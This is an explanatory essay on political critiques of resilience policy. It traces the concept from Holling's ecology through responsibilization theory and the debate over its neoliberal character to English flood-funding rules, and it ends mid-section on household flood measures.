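# Political critiques of resilience: burden-shifting, the acceptance of harm, and AI

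## What do resilience and responsibilization mean?

Resilience is the capacity of a person, community or system to absorb a shock, recover from it or change in response to it. Ecologists, engineers and psychologists used the word before governments did, but since about 2000 resilience has become a standard aim of disaster planning, climate policy, national security and foreign aid. Criticism has grown too, with many geographers and political theorists arguing that resilience policy shifts burdens onto individuals and communities, makes harm seem normal and protects unjust arrangements. Defenders reply that people who live with floods or epidemics need the capacity to cope, whatever else their governments do. The dispute now extends to AI resilience, which is society's capacity to limit and recover from the harms of AI systems once those systems exist and spread.

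Resilience came into policy largely from ecology. Responsibilization came from criminology, where it began more as a description than a criticism. Critics now use it to mean making people answerable for risks that someone else used to manage or helped to cause.

### Holling's forest

*The Evolution of Resilience* (2020) traces the English word "resilience" to Francis Bacon, who wrote about the resilience of echoes. It then follows the word's use by engineers to describe wooden and steel beams, and later by psychologists to describe people who recover from adversity. The version of the concept that has most influenced policy comes from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling.

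*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes resilience from stability. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change and persist, with the relationships inside it intact. Stability is its ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and the faster it returns and the less it swings, the more stable it is. Ecologists had inherited from physics the habit of asking how closely a population keeps to its equilibrium. That question suits an engineer designing a device for narrow, predictable conditions, but for fish in a lake, exposed to weather, sewage and nets, Holling thought it more useful to ask whether the population would persist.

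Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect whose caterpillars attack the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the budworm was very rare. While it is rare, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. Once the fir is mature and a run of unusually dry years arrives, the budworm escapes the predators and parasites that keep it down, multiplies, and kills so many trees that its own numbers collapse. Spruce and birch, which suffer less or not at all, then gain ground, and young fir comes up again. The forest is unstable, but these swings keep all the species in it, and Holling concluded that the instability makes the community resilient.

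Holling pictured such a system as a path spiralling down into a bowl with a slice missing from one side. The bottom is the equilibrium, and a path that crosses the gap ends in extinction. Resilience then has two measures. The first is the size of the region from which paths still reach the bottom, which Holling called the domain of attraction. The second is the height of the gap's lowest point above the bottom, which shows how far the underlying forces would have to change before every path left through the gap. A system can appear unchanged while that height falls. Holling describes a small crater lake in Italy that kept its low productivity while the land around it passed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which seems to have slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake quickly changed to a different state.

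Holling argued that a fishery managed for the largest steady catch might become less resilient because the catch is kept steady, so that a chance event it could once have absorbed would destroy it. He recommended keeping options open and preserving variety, on the assumption that future events will be unexpected. This approach does not require precise forecasts, which helps explain its appeal to officials who face terrorism or a changing climate.

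Calling a system resilient also doesn't imply that it deserves to persist. After fishing collapsed the sturgeon, herring and whitefish stocks in parts of the Great Lakes, the stocks stayed low even when the pressure eased, so the depleted state was persistent too. *Resilience for Whom* (Cretney, 2014) quotes Brian Walker and David Salt, who write on resilience in social and ecological systems: "Undesirable states of systems can be very resilient". This is a technical point about a lake, but in a society someone has to decide which state is undesirable, and landlords and tenants may disagree.

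### The word goes into policy

Infrastructure was one of the early fields to take up the idea of resilience from ecology. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* recounts how Amory and L. Hunter Lovins, in their book *Brittle Power*, called for a design science of resilience and acknowledged a debt to Holling. Disaster planning adopted the term later. The UN's 1994 guidance, the Yokohama Strategy, was subtitled *Guidelines for Natural Disaster Prevention, Preparedness and Mitigation*. In January 2005, governments at the World Conference on Disaster Reduction in Kobe, Japan, adopted the *Hyogo Framework for Action 2005-2015*, subtitled *Building the Resilience of Nations and Communities to Disasters*.

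The Kobe text reaffirms the Yokohama principles and calls for special emphasis on prevention, so those two titles don't mark the moment when resilience displaced prevention. It assigns each state the primary responsibility for protecting people on its territory, and it also calls for more local responsibility, accompanied by resources and authority. The UN's disaster office, then known as UNISDR, later analysed about 35,000 documents on disaster risk, comparing usage from 2000 to 2014. Use of "resilience" and "adaptation" was growing, while "prevention" remained among the nine most common terms.

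The word also spread to climate and aid policy. In 2010 a discussion paper for Britain's Department for International Development, in a series on *Strengthening Climate Resilience*, compared sixteen authors' views of the concept. According to Cretney, it found that each author's discipline had strongly shaped their view. By 2014 the World Bank, the World Food Programme and the Swiss development agency all had resilience programmes, and armed forces and security planners had adopted the language too. *The Evolution of Resilience* dates much of the security interest to the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people readily accepted the need to become more resilient as a public good.

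In ordinary political speech, resilience came to mean bouncing back, and Cretney reports that governments most often act on this version. Bouncing back is close to what Holling in 1973 called stability, which he contrasted with resilience. He later renamed it "engineering resilience", which added to the confusion. The UN's current definition, in *Resilience* (2017) by UNDRR (the successor to UNISDR), includes both the ability to "transform" and the restoration of a society's essential basic structures. A definition this wide commits its users to little, so the word alone is poor evidence of what a programme does.

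### One river town, three responses

Take a town on a river where the cheapest rented houses stand on the lowest ground.

Prevention means acting on the source of a harm to make it less likely or stop it from occurring. The town could build an embankment to keep the river out, or it could have banned building on the low ground before anyone lived there. The UN glossary entry, UNDRR's *Prevention*, includes both kinds of measure among its examples.

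Adaptation means adjusting to a hazard so that it does less damage, without changing its source. To adapt to flooding, for example, households move their fuse boxes upstairs, tile the ground floor and keep a bag packed, and the council installs a siren.

Transformation changes the social arrangements that make people vulnerable. If the poorest people in a town live where it floods, on leases so short that nobody bothers to improve the houses, transformation would mean secure tenancies, affordable homes on higher ground, and a vote for the tenants when the council decides where to build.

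These distinctions are less clear than the example suggests. An embankment prevents a house from flooding, but it is an adaptation if the harm in question is the warming climate that swells the river. The right term therefore depends on which harm, and which source of it, a speaker has in mind. Critics also tend to contrast prevention with resilience, whereas UNDRR's *Disaster risk reduction* treats preventing new risk as one way to strengthen resilience. And ecologists use "transformation" for any shift of a system from one state to another, whether or not the new state is fairer.

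### Where responsibilization comes from

Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, argued that over thirty years people in Britain had come to treat high crime rates as ordinary, a risk to manage much as they managed road traffic. Ministers could see that police, courts and prisons would not control crime alone, and that admitting this would be politically disastrous. Some responded with displays of punishment. More quietly, government also began to act through others. It persuaded car makers to build in better security, encouraged insurers to give discounts where Neighbourhood Watch schemes operated, advised retailers and sent leaflets to households. One proposal would have threatened shops with the cost of prosecuting people who stole from them.

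This was the responsibilization strategy, and Garland stressed that it was not simply off-loading. The state's agencies grew over the same period and took on the extra work of coordinating everyone else. Where the strategy succeeded, it left central government more powerful than before. But Garland thought it eroded the idea of the state as the public's primary protector.

In a related argument, the criminologist Pat O'Malley (1992) held in *Risk, power and crime prevention* that techniques for managing risk do not spread simply because they are efficient, and that their place and form depend largely on the political programmes with which they are aligned. In a 2009 dictionary of policing, he defined responsibilization as making people individually responsible for a task that used to be the duty of another, usually a state agency, or that nobody had recognised as a responsibility at all.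 The survey *Responsibilisation in Govermentality Literature* (Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand, 2017) opens with this definition. A household that has to look up its own flood risk may have taken over the council's job, or may have acquired a job that no one did before. The definition covers both cases, but a burden has moved only in the first.

Much of the theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the term governmentality for governing people by shaping how they govern themselves. For example, a campaign can teach smokers to see themselves as managers of their own health, so that they choose to quit without being ordered to. The sociologist Nikolas Rose, in *Government and Control*, applied the idea to the welfare states of the late twentieth century. He found it widely argued that the state should stop guaranteeing security and become a partner and facilitator,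 and that each person should be obliged to be prudent and provide for their family's safety, often with help from private insurers and security firms. Rose did not think the state was secretly directing all this, and he added that people can refuse to go along with such schemes.

Juhila and colleagues cite the sociologist Ronen Shamir for the view that responsibilization depends on a kind of moral agent, modelled on the entrepreneur, who accepts the duty as his own. This makes it easy to blame people for their losses. When people treat a flood loss as the result of a tenant's bad choice, they overlook the part played by the short lease and the low rent.

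Neoliberalism is a way of governing that extends markets and competition and expects people to manage their own risks. Thompson, in *Responsibility and neo-liberalism*, lists its traditional marks as reliance on competitive markets, deregulation, and the privatisation of public assets. Critics of resilience often treat responsibilization as neoliberalism in everyday practice. Juhila and colleagues prefer the term "advanced liberalism", because governments of the left and the right, from Finland to Australia, have used techniques of responsibilization. They keep "neoliberalism" for the political doctrine. Whether resilience thinking has an affinity with the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek is a separate dispute. *'Governmentality' and the Problem of Crime* warns that the governmentality literature contains no general thesis to apply to crime control, only objects to examine and lines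 of enquiry. It can suggest where a burden might have moved, but researchers still have to check whether it did.

### Three charges that can come apart

Critics usually make their complaints together, and in a bad case all of them may be true. But they are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The burden-shifting charge is that resilience policy makes individuals or communities pay for, work on or take the blame for a risk that the state or another powerful body used to manage or helped to cause. This charge can be true when other critiques of resilience are not. Suppose the government stops maintaining the embankment along a stretch of river where rich people have bought villas for the view, and tells them to protect themselves. The burden has moved to the owners, but they are suing, so nobody has come to regard flooding as normal, and it is hard to say which injustice the change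 protects.

Establishing the charge of burden-shifting requires comparing who held the legal duty, who spent the money and the hours, and who bore the losses before and after the change. Falling public spending alongside rising household costs would support the charge. Evidence that public money and authority came with the new duties would count against it, as would evidence that the state had never protected the place. It also matters who receives the duty. Juhila and colleagues describe how Sweden in the 1990s moved the job of housing homeless people from the state and municipal housing companies to local social authorities, which are also public bodies. Attitudes are weaker evidence, because accepting a duty does not show who ends up paying for it. *Responsibilisation revisited*, a postal survey in one Australian jurisdiction, found that people's views of the police influenced how far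 they accepted responsibility for crime control.

The normalisation charge is that people and governments come to treat an avoidable harm as part of life and stop asking for action on its source. This can happen without shifting any burden to households. If the state rehouses and fully compensates everyone after each flood, and after the fifth flood nobody asks for an embankment any more, the harm has become normal even though the state has kept all its duties. Garland makes a similar distinction. Alongside responsibilization, he lists "defining deviance down", in which police and prosecutors let minor offences drop out of the system or treat them more lightly. This gives citizens no new duty, though some victims objected.

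Garland's case also complicates the charge, because in his account high crime came to seem normal first and the new strategies were a response. A survey showing that people in resilience programmes accept flooding more calmly would therefore prove little, since places with frequent floods get both the programmes and the calm. A better study would compare similar people with and without the training, and ask whether they still want the embankment and still hold anyone responsible for its absence. If trained residents demanded prevention more strongly than untrained ones, that would count against the charge.

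The last term, status-quo preservation, means keeping or restoring existing institutions and distributions of power, including unjust ones. Suppose the government builds the river town a new embankment at public expense. The flooding stops, so no one has normalised it, and the tenants have paid nothing and taken on no new duties. But they still have the same short leases from the same landlord, whose property is now safer. As the example suggests, prevention can protect an unjust arrangement just as well as resilience can, so a critic who objects to resilience in particular needs to show that resilience does so more often or more effectively.

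The relevant evidence for whether resilience programmes preserve unjust arrangements is who held the land, the secure tenancies and the seats on the planning board before a disaster, and who holds them some years later. Recovery money distributed according to earlier property values would support the charge, and lasting gains for the worst-off would weaken it. Stated intentions are weak evidence either way. Cretney describes the Transition Towns movement, which began in Britain in 2005 and uses the language of resilience to argue for a different economy, but concedes that there is little research on such groups. Finding that nothing changed is also not enough to establish the charge. Unjust arrangements often survive a disaster without help from any policy, so the critic has to show that the resilience programme made their survival more likely.

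## Is resilience a neoliberal idea?

All three charges would be easier to prove if resilience were inherently tied to a particular politics. A critic who found the word in a flood plan would then have reason to expect burden-shifting before looking at the budget. Many critics believe something like this, but they disagree about how closely resilience and neoliberalism are connected. Resilience might be neoliberal by nature, so that anyone who adopts it also adopts a neoliberal way of governing. It might be neoliberal by affinity, resembling free-market thought enough that people who believe in one easily accept the other. Or it might be neoliberal only by use, because particular governments have put it to neoliberal purposes. The literature often blurs these possibilities. Mavelli's *Resilience beyond neoliberalism* quotes descriptions that make different claims, ranging from a "proximity"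 between resilience and neoliberal doctrines to "embedded neoliberalism".

### From fisheries to free markets

Most later writers on the question are responding to *Genealogies of resilience* (Walker and Cooper, 2011), which sought to explain how an idea from the ecology of fish and forests had reached central banks, counter-terrorism agencies and the World Bank within a few decades. Walker and Cooper argued that it spread because it had an "intuitive ideological fit" with Friedrich Hayek's philosophy.

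They start with Holling's 1973 paper, which they read as an attack on the orthodoxy of industrial fishing and forestry. They compare its warning about steady catches to the economist Hyman Minsky's theory of financial crises, in which the expectation of stability is itself destabilising. At this point in their account, resilience has little to appeal to supporters of free markets.

Walker and Cooper think the problem began when Holling widened his subject to include societies. In the 1990s he helped to found the Resilience Alliance, a consortium of environmental scientists who came to study societies and ecosystems as single systems. Their main model, the adaptive cycle, has four phases: rapid growth, a stable phase of conservation, collapse, and a reorganisation from which new growth begins. Holling used the word "capital" for the potential a system has available for change, whether financial,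 organisational or biological. The cover text of *Panarchy*, the book he edited with Lance Gunderson in 2002, lists capitalism alongside forests as an example of such a system. Walker and Cooper object that a theory of this kind makes the results of political decisions look like natural events.

Hayek reached a similar view through economics. In 1945 he argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which prices combine without anyone's direction. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why. In his 1974 Nobel Prize lecture, he argued that economies resemble organisms, too complex for anyone to predict in detail, and that governments that try to steer them may cause long crises. He also used the lecture to attack *The Limits to Growth*, a report that had warned that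 exponential growth would undermine the biosphere. Later he described the market order as a product of natural evolution, and in a 1978 text he wrote that the proof of a society's rules lies in the "resilience" and expansion of the order they make possible.

The later Hayek, like Holling, rejected equilibrium, so that rejection doesn't separate resilience from neoliberalism. The two can seem opposed because critics of neoliberalism usually focus on the Chicago School of economics, whose models have markets settling into equilibrium.

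Walker and Cooper then trace the idea through security and development policy. The 2007 US *National Strategy for Homeland Security* said that Americans must accept "a certain level of risk as a permanent condition", and offered resilience as the response to threats that nobody could fully prevent. In 2008 the World Bank, the World Resources Institute and two UN agencies published *Roots of Resilience*, which recommended that the rural poor build up businesses that depend on healthy ecosystems. Walker and Cooper read this advice as a tacit admission that development now meant surviving the damage done by earlier development, rather than reaching the living standards of rich countries.

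### Does resilience absorb its critics?

Walker and Cooper conclude that nobody can challenge resilience thinking in its own terms, and that only a movement of thought from outside could contest it. They point out that the theory of complex systems grew out of libertarian, environmentalist and often left-wing attacks on the command-and-control planning of the Cold War, and that governments and banks then adopted it. To explain how a criticism became a management method, they draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that complex social systems feed on departures from the normal, and that anyone who wants to change such a system has to work inside it.

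Part of Walker and Cooper's argument is about institutions, and historians can check it. The World Bank is a decent example. In the 1990s it responded to environmental critics by hiring environmental organisations as consultants and presenting dams as a help to sustainability. The other part of the argument is that no objection made in resilience theory's own terms could count against the theory. That fits the adaptive cycle fairly well, because it is hard to count a collapse against a model in which every collapse leads to renewal. It doesn't fit Holling's original 1973 concept, which allows someone to say that a policy has made a fishery more fragile while catches still look healthy, or that a depleted lake is both resilient and bad.

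The absorption thesis has its own problem with evidence. If every reform that officials make in response to a critic counts as absorption, no reform can count as the critic's success.

### What a resemblance proves

Walker and Cooper concede that Holling never cited Hayek. This doesn't refute their argument, which is mainly that Hayek's philosophy had made policymakers receptive to the Resilience Alliance. But that claim needs evidence of what policymakers had read and why they chose this idea over others. A similarity between the two theories can't show this, because one may have come from the other, both may have drawn on a third, or the same problem may have prompted both. Holling and Hayek each doubted that the physics of simple systems was a good model for their subject, but by the 1970s so did many people with no interest in free markets.

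The inference from shared ideas to shared politics is weaker still. Hayek and Holling both start from the premise that nobody can predict a complex system in detail. But Hayek's case against planning also needs the premise that market prices combine scattered knowledge better than any authority could. Holling's argument about fisheries has no such premise, and his advice to keep options open may well require forbidding a profitable catch.

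The best counterexample comes from Walker and Cooper's own article. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Andrew Haldane, then a director at the Bank of England, compared the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers to the SARS epidemic. He thought both showed a complex, adaptive network under stress. He and several central bankers abroad shared Hayek's doubts about forecasting but drew the opposite conclusion about regulation. Nout Wellink, who chaired the committee that sets international banking standards, wanted new rules to constrain systemic risk and make the financial system more resilient. Officials were therefore telling bankers to become resilient. Walker and Cooper find it "more than ironic" that Hayek's influence turned up inside a central bank. A simpler explanation is that distrust of prediction supports markets or regulators only when combined with a further premise.

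Walker and Cooper could reply that such rules only keep a crisis-prone system going. They might be right, but this is the criticism that resilience preserves the status quo, which doesn't depend on any link to Hayek.

### Government at a distance

Jonathan Joseph, a scholar of international relations, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that hardly depends on this ancestry. In *Resilience as embedded neoliberalism*, Joseph (2013) examined policy documents and found that, despite the talk of systems, resilience in practice was closer to a way of governing that emphasises individual responsibility. He made this claim mainly about what he called the Anglo-Saxon understanding of resilience.

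The argument builds on Foucault's idea of governmentality. A government might, for example, announce that floods are coming and that it can't stop them all, then publish guidance, set benchmarks, and monitor which districts have drawn up a plan. Residents then learn about the risk and prepare for it without being ordered to. Joseph and Juncos (2019), in *Resilience as an emergent European project*, list the features that make such a programme neoliberal: officials facilitate and monitor from a distance, hand over responsibility for managing crises, rely heavily on charities and private firms, and present disasters as opportunities for enterprise.

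In *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, Joseph (2016) argued that, in international interventions, past failures to govern complex societies become a reason to shift even more responsibility onto the people who live in them.

Joseph is mostly making a claim about how resilience is used. He treats it as a tool that officials adopted because it suited how they already governed, not as a concept in its own right. That makes his account easier to defend than a genealogy, since no one has to show that a civil servant took up Hayek's ideas. It also limits what the evidence can establish, because documents show what governments ask of people but, as Joseph accepts, may not show what happens in practice.

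### Who gains when nobody looks for causes?

*A social theory of resilience* (McKeown, Bui and Glenn, 2021) argues that most writers in Foucault's tradition set aside the question of who holds power. Its account is Marxist and starts from vulnerability. People need resilience only because something can hurt them, so a theory of resilience should explain why some people are easier to hurt than others.

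Critics argue that resilience thinkers avoid asking what causes crises. Mainstream policymakers treat shocks, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, as "black swans", events that no one could have foreseen. In a more philosophical version, causes are unknowable in principle because they emerge from countless interactions. In both cases, the critics say, resilience thinkers stop looking for causes and focus on coping afterwards.

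McKeown and colleagues answer this with critical realism, a philosophy which holds that social structures such as class and gender have causal powers whether or not anyone notices them. Nobody can say which bank will fail on which day, but if private property relations produce insecurity often enough for people to expect it, governments could act on the source beforehand. Their example is the 2011 riots in London and other English cities. David Cameron, then prime minister, spoke of a broken society and of criminality, and attention moved away from the economic conditions behind the riots.

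This is a strong point, and it doesn't depend on Hayek's work. An official who treats a foreseeable harm as unpredictable will neglect prevention. The point is weaker for storms and earthquakes, and McKeown and colleagues accept that evacuation plans and shelters are legitimate and necessary.

McKeown and colleagues' explanation of why resilience spread is less convincing. They credit a "neoliberal thought collective", a phrase from the historians Philip Mirowski and Dieter Plehwe for the organised network of neoliberal intellectuals, whose interests the idea serves. But an idea can suit people who did nothing to promote it. Evidence of promotion would be members of the network writing the strategies or paying for them. It also isn't clear what would count against the thesis. McKeown and colleagues list austerity, stimulus packages and debt relief for banks among the responses to a crisis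 that resilience thinking supposedly favours. Austerity and stimulus are close to opposites, so an idea that favours both gives little reason to choose one over the other.

### An elastic idea

The geographer Vlad Mykhnenko thinks the alarm is out of proportion. *Resilience: A Right-Wingers' Ploy?* (Mykhnenko, 2016) begins by showing that the concept has many origins. In 1930 a writer on economics compared an economy after a crisis to a boxer who has been knocked down, and called the ability to get up again "economic resiliency". The earliest review of resilience research that Mykhnenko found appeared in a textile journal in 1947. *The Evolution of Resilience* also warns against forcing the word's many meanings into a unified theory. If resilience has no single meaning, it is hard to see how it could be inherently neoliberal.

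Mykhnenko's main argument is that resilience can serve many different political positions. Greens, anarchists and anti-capitalists use the idea, and the founding handbook of the Transition movement has the word in its title. Some of these writers even praise self-reliance, which critics treat as the telltale sign of neoliberalism. The writers who praise it see a self-sufficient local economy as a defence against global trade.

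He also offers numbers, which are less persuasive. He counted 24,146 academic papers on resilience up to June 2015, against 51,425 on sustainability, and only about a tenth of the resilience research came from the social sciences. He also made a word cloud from the titles of 331 publications in law, planning, political science and neighbouring fields, and noted that "public sector" and "reform" were missing. But a scholar can defend spending cuts without putting "reform" in a title, and the critics are accusing governments, not scholars.

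Mykhnenko's evidence on governments is mixed. He says that the United States was slow to take up the term, and notes that neither the 2002 nor the 2006 *National Security Strategy* mentions it. But resilience is central to a different document, the 2007 homeland security strategy that Walker and Cooper quote.

His British case is the Big Society, which Cameron launched in May 2010 to encourage citizens and communities to solve their own problems. Mykhnenko considers it the most far-reaching attempt to remake a country through self-help, and it failed. The organisation at its centre, the Big Society Network, collapsed in November 2014 after spending at least £2.5 million of public money. Its organisers had predicted that a million groups would sign up for local improvement projects, but only 64 did. Responsibilities may still have shifted from the state to communities, because a council can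 close a youth club whether or not volunteers come forward to run another.

Mykhnenko judges the danger "highly exaggerated", though he grants that governments could use resilience to shift responsibility onto others. He adds that free-market politicians had the ideas of the invisible hand and rugged individualism long before they had resilience. That is a good reason to doubt that resilience causes such policies, though it might still make them easier to defend.

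### Past liberalism altogether?

The political theorist David Chandler argued in his 2014 book *Resilience: The Governance of Complexity* that resilience is a post-liberal idea, and he thinks both sides have misclassified it. In Humbert and Joseph's summary (*Introduction: the politics of resilience*, 2019), liberals picture a person who reasons and chooses independently, while post-liberals see people as bound up in surroundings too complex to master. States cannot master this complexity either, so programmes they impose from above produce new vulnerabilities. Governments can only work through what people already do and help them learn and adapt. On this view, resilience breaks with the calculating individual of market economics as much as with the welfare state.

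Chandler isn't recommending any of this. McKeown and colleagues, who reject his classification, report that he likened this way of thinking to Marx's commodity fetishism because it makes the market seem natural. By 2019 he was arguing that resilience, with its focus on adaptation, could only sustain what already exists. So he shares much of the critics' dislike, and they disagree largely about whether what they dislike is new.

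*The rise of resilience after the financial crises* (McKeown and Glenn, 2018) presents resilience as a further phase in a long shift from a state that provides to one that enables and promotes self-reliance, rather than as a break with neoliberalism. Humbert and Joseph report Mavelli's argument that neoliberalism was always divided between the Chicago School's rational calculation and Hayek's "leap of faith" in a market that no one can predict. If so, Chandler can't use unknowability to mark the point where neoliberalism ends, because Hayek had already accepted it. Walker and Cooper's history proves that a thinker can give up on prediction and remain a neoliberal, although it doesn't prove that he must.

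Chandler seems to accept something close to this. In *Introduction: Resilience and the Anthropocene*, Grove and Chandler (2016) describe a growing view among critical scholars that people make the links between resilience and neoliberal government in particular settings. Grove and Chandler decline to assume that resilience has any necessary political commitments.

Joseph has moved in the same direction. He and Humbert still think that resilience has a strong link to neoliberalism, but they wanted critics to look past that link and collected cases that fit it badly. Wandji studied people living along an African border left by colonial rule who maintain their trade and social life across it in spite of the state. Michelsen and De Orellana studied the alt-right, a far-right movement whose members present themselves as a threatened native people and speak of white survival. Its members use resilience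 to mean refusing to change. This use doesn't make the concept more appealing, but it is far from the flexible, enterprising individual of neoliberal policy.

### The same word under different states

If free-market thinking made officials receptive to resilience, the idea should have spread furthest where such thinking was strongest. Joseph's *Varieties of Resilience* (2018) comes closest to testing this. It compares policy documents on security, disaster management and overseas aid from Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the European Union.

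The prediction roughly holds. Joseph found the most developed and influential version of resilience in Britain, and too little in France to justify a full chapter. French officials debated the term, but Joseph (2013), in *Resilience in UK and French Security Strategy*, found that it was seen there as an Anglo-Saxon import. British documents put more emphasis on how the population responds to a crisis, while the French and German approaches rely more on the state and the law.

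Governments that disagree about resilience inside the EU largely agree about it in foreign aid, where Joseph found European and American policy remarkably similar. He attributes this to the consensus among bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and to the weaker pressure on the EU in its external policy. Another reason may be that voters can punish a government that tells them to look after themselves, whereas people who receive aid abroad can't vote in the donors' elections.

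French reluctance can't settle whether resilience is neoliberal by nature, because a critic who thinks it is could reply that France resisted the idea for exactly that reason. A better test would be a state that adopted resilience and used it for purposes that weren't neoliberal. Germany and the EU's foreign policy both come closer to this. Joseph's working paper *The Resilience Turn in German Development Strategy and Humanitarian Intervention* (2017) reports tensions in the German debate that suggest other political forces are at work beside the neoliberal ones. Joseph and Juncos, who conducted nine interviews with EU diplomats and officials in 2017 and 2018, found that the EU had borrowed the language of resilience from other international organisations and fitted it around its existing routines and its commitment to universal liberal values. Practice had changed rather little, and some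 interviewees claimed that the EU had been building resilience all along under other names.

Joseph's comparison is a limited test. It covers only Western governments and their main policy papers, not local projects. He also didn't try to separate possible causes, and an English buzzword might spread fastest between English-speaking ministries whatever their economic policies.

Even so, the claim that resilience is neoliberal by nature is false, because bank regulators adopted it, along with its doubts about prediction, and used it to argue for tighter constraints on finance. The claim that the two have an affinity holds only in a modest form. Hayek and Holling did share a premise, and a government that already wanted to do less would find resilience appealing, but regulators and green localists have found it appealing too. The claim that resilience has been used for neoliberal ends has the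 best support, for British domestic policy and for much Western aid. It has to be established for each programme separately. Strategy papers show only what officials asked people to do, so finding out who then paid requires budgets and household accounts.

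## Does resilience policy shift costs onto households and communities?

Britain is a useful place to examine who bears the costs of resilience policy, because ministers there have used the language of resilience for both floods and poverty. English flood policy has placed more demands on householders over the past two decades or so. After 2010, ministers also urged people on low incomes to become more resilient while cutting the benefits they lived on. The charge of burden-shifting applies differently to the two cases, partly because "burden" covers several things, and one can shift without the others.

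### Duty, cost, blame and power

A duty is an obligation to act, whether a law imposes it or officials expect it. Costs include money, hours of work and losses. Blame falls on whoever people hold responsible when something goes wrong. Decision-making power belongs to whoever chooses the response and controls the budget.

In the river town, the council might pay for a flood siren but ask a residents' group to run it and decide where it goes. The group then has a duty and some power. If the council stops paying a year later, the group also takes on the cost. If the siren fails and the local paper attacks the group, the group takes the blame too. Critics most fear an arrangement in which residents have the duty, the cost and the blame while the council keeps the power.

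Resilience policy can shift costs onto households even when it reduces the total. Suppose, using invented figures, that floods cost a district £10m in an average year, of which households bear 30 per cent, or £3m, and insurers, the council and central government bear £7m. A resilience programme then cuts the total to £8m, but the household share rises to 60 per cent. Households now pay £4.8m, which is £1.8m more than before. The others pay £3.2m, which is £3.8m less.

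The £2m fall in the district's total losses doesn't show how residents fared. A rise in the share paid by households doesn't prove the charge of burden-shifting either, because the amount they pay may still fall. If the programme had cut losses to £4m, households paying 60 per cent would have paid £2.4m, less than the £3m they paid at the start. With losses at £8m, they are worse off once their share passes 37.5 per cent.

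The programme in the example is still worth having, since the other parties could pay households £1.8m and remain £2m better off. The complaint is about who keeps the gain. A full account would also include what residents spent on protecting their homes, and would count tenants separately from the owners of riverside villas.

### From flood defence to flood risk management

*Institutional inertia and policy innovation for climate change adaptation* (Harries and Penning-Rowsell, 2010) traces how flood policy expanded beyond warnings and defences, the only priorities listed in the official strategy in 1993. After a major flood in 1998, an independent review concluded that engineered defences alone could never protect communities against the most extreme floods. In 2004 a government-sponsored study estimated that, if spending on defences stayed level, yearly flood damage in England and Wales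 would rise from £1 billion to between £1.6 billion and £29 billion by the 2080s. In 2005 the government adopted a broader mix of measures, including planning controls, wetlands that hold back water, and protection for individual homes.

Butler and Pidgeon (2011), in *From 'Flood Defence' to 'Flood Risk Management'*, describe this as a redistribution of responsibility towards private citizens. To learn how people were negotiating and contesting the change, they interviewed 44 flood professionals and held discussion groups with 50 residents of Sheffield, Oxford and Gloucester, which had all flooded badly in 2007. Escobar and Demeritt, in *Flooding and the framing of risk*, see official risk communication as an example of Rose's idea of government through prudence.

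It is harder to say whether a duty moved. English law gives the Environment Agency, the public body that manages most flood risk, the power to build defences but no duty to do so. Householders therefore lost no legal right to protection, though many had probably come to expect it. Small clusters of houses had often received no public investment in reducing their flood risk because defending them cost too much per property. The 2004 study gave this unfairness as one reason for a broader mix of measures. For people in those houses, advice on protecting their own homes added to what little public help they had.

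The state also kept building flood defences. Harries and Penning-Rowsell interviewed people planning for floods along the Thames between Windsor and Richmond and found a lasting preference for large engineering works, which planners justified by saying that the public wanted them. Fewer than 6 per cent of at-risk householders who had never been flooded had taken even the simplest precautions, and two-fifths of residents in at-risk areas didn't know they were at risk. People who don't know they are at risk can hardly have accepted responsibility for protecting themselves, but they still bear the losses when it floods.

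### Local contributions

Communities can also pay through contributions to flood schemes. The *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025) from Defra, the environment ministry, has been in force since April 2026. It allows central funding to cover all of the first £3m of a new scheme and 90 per cent of the cost above that. A £10m embankment could get £9.3m, leaving the council, a water company, local businesses or other partners to find the remaining £700,000. Repairs to existing defences can receive full funding if they go beyond routine maintenance.

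Eligible schemes aren't guaranteed funding, though. Defra ranks them by dividing their net benefits by the central funding they need, so a local contribution moves a scheme up the list. Suppose two towns each want a £3m embankment with net benefits of £12m. The first has nothing to contribute, so its scheme scores 4. The second raises £1m and needs only £2m from Defra, so its scheme scores 6 and is more likely to be funded, even though neither town has to contribute.

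Defra has partly countered this by reserving at least 20 per cent of investment for the most deprived fifth of areas and at least 40 per cent for the most deprived two-fifths. This protects deprived areas as a group, but among them, councils with some savings still have an advantage over those without.

Councils' comments on the reform support the concern about cost. Their national association, the LGA, pointed out that they would still have to find extra money for schemes above £3m. North Yorkshire Council reported that schemes already under way, including those at Kirkbymoorside and in the Upper Dales, would stay on the old rules and still need money from its flood reserve. These costs fall on local budgets, so residents may experience them as cuts to other services, such as a library closure, rather than as a bill for flooding.

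The National Flood Forum, a flood charity, welcomed the new rules but warned that total funding was not growing significantly. The government's figures support this. The floods minister, Emma Hardy (2026), told Parliament that the government had invested £2.65 billion over the two years to March 2026 and would invest £4.2 billion over the next three. The yearly average therefore rises from about £1.33 billion to £1.4 billion, or roughly 6 per cent before inflation. The state is not retreating, but if the risk grows faster than the budget, households may bear more of it even if no minister has decided that they should.

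Hardy also announced that "properties benefiting" will replace "properties better protected" as the measure of success. The new measure will count homes that gain from maintenance, natural flood management or work on the building itself. This rewards useful projects that the old measure missed, but a rising count will be a poor guide to how much risk each household still carries.

### Who should buy the flood door?

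*Applying behavioural insights to property flood resilience*, a government summary, gives flood doors, hard floors and raised electrics as examples of measures people can install. *Developing the evidence base for flood resistance and resilience*, another official report, found such measures worthwhile for society in buildings with at least a 4 per cent chance of flooding each year. It found them worthwhile for householders at the same threshold if insurance premiums and other terms reflect flood risk, but otherwise only when the annual chance is at least 10 per cent.

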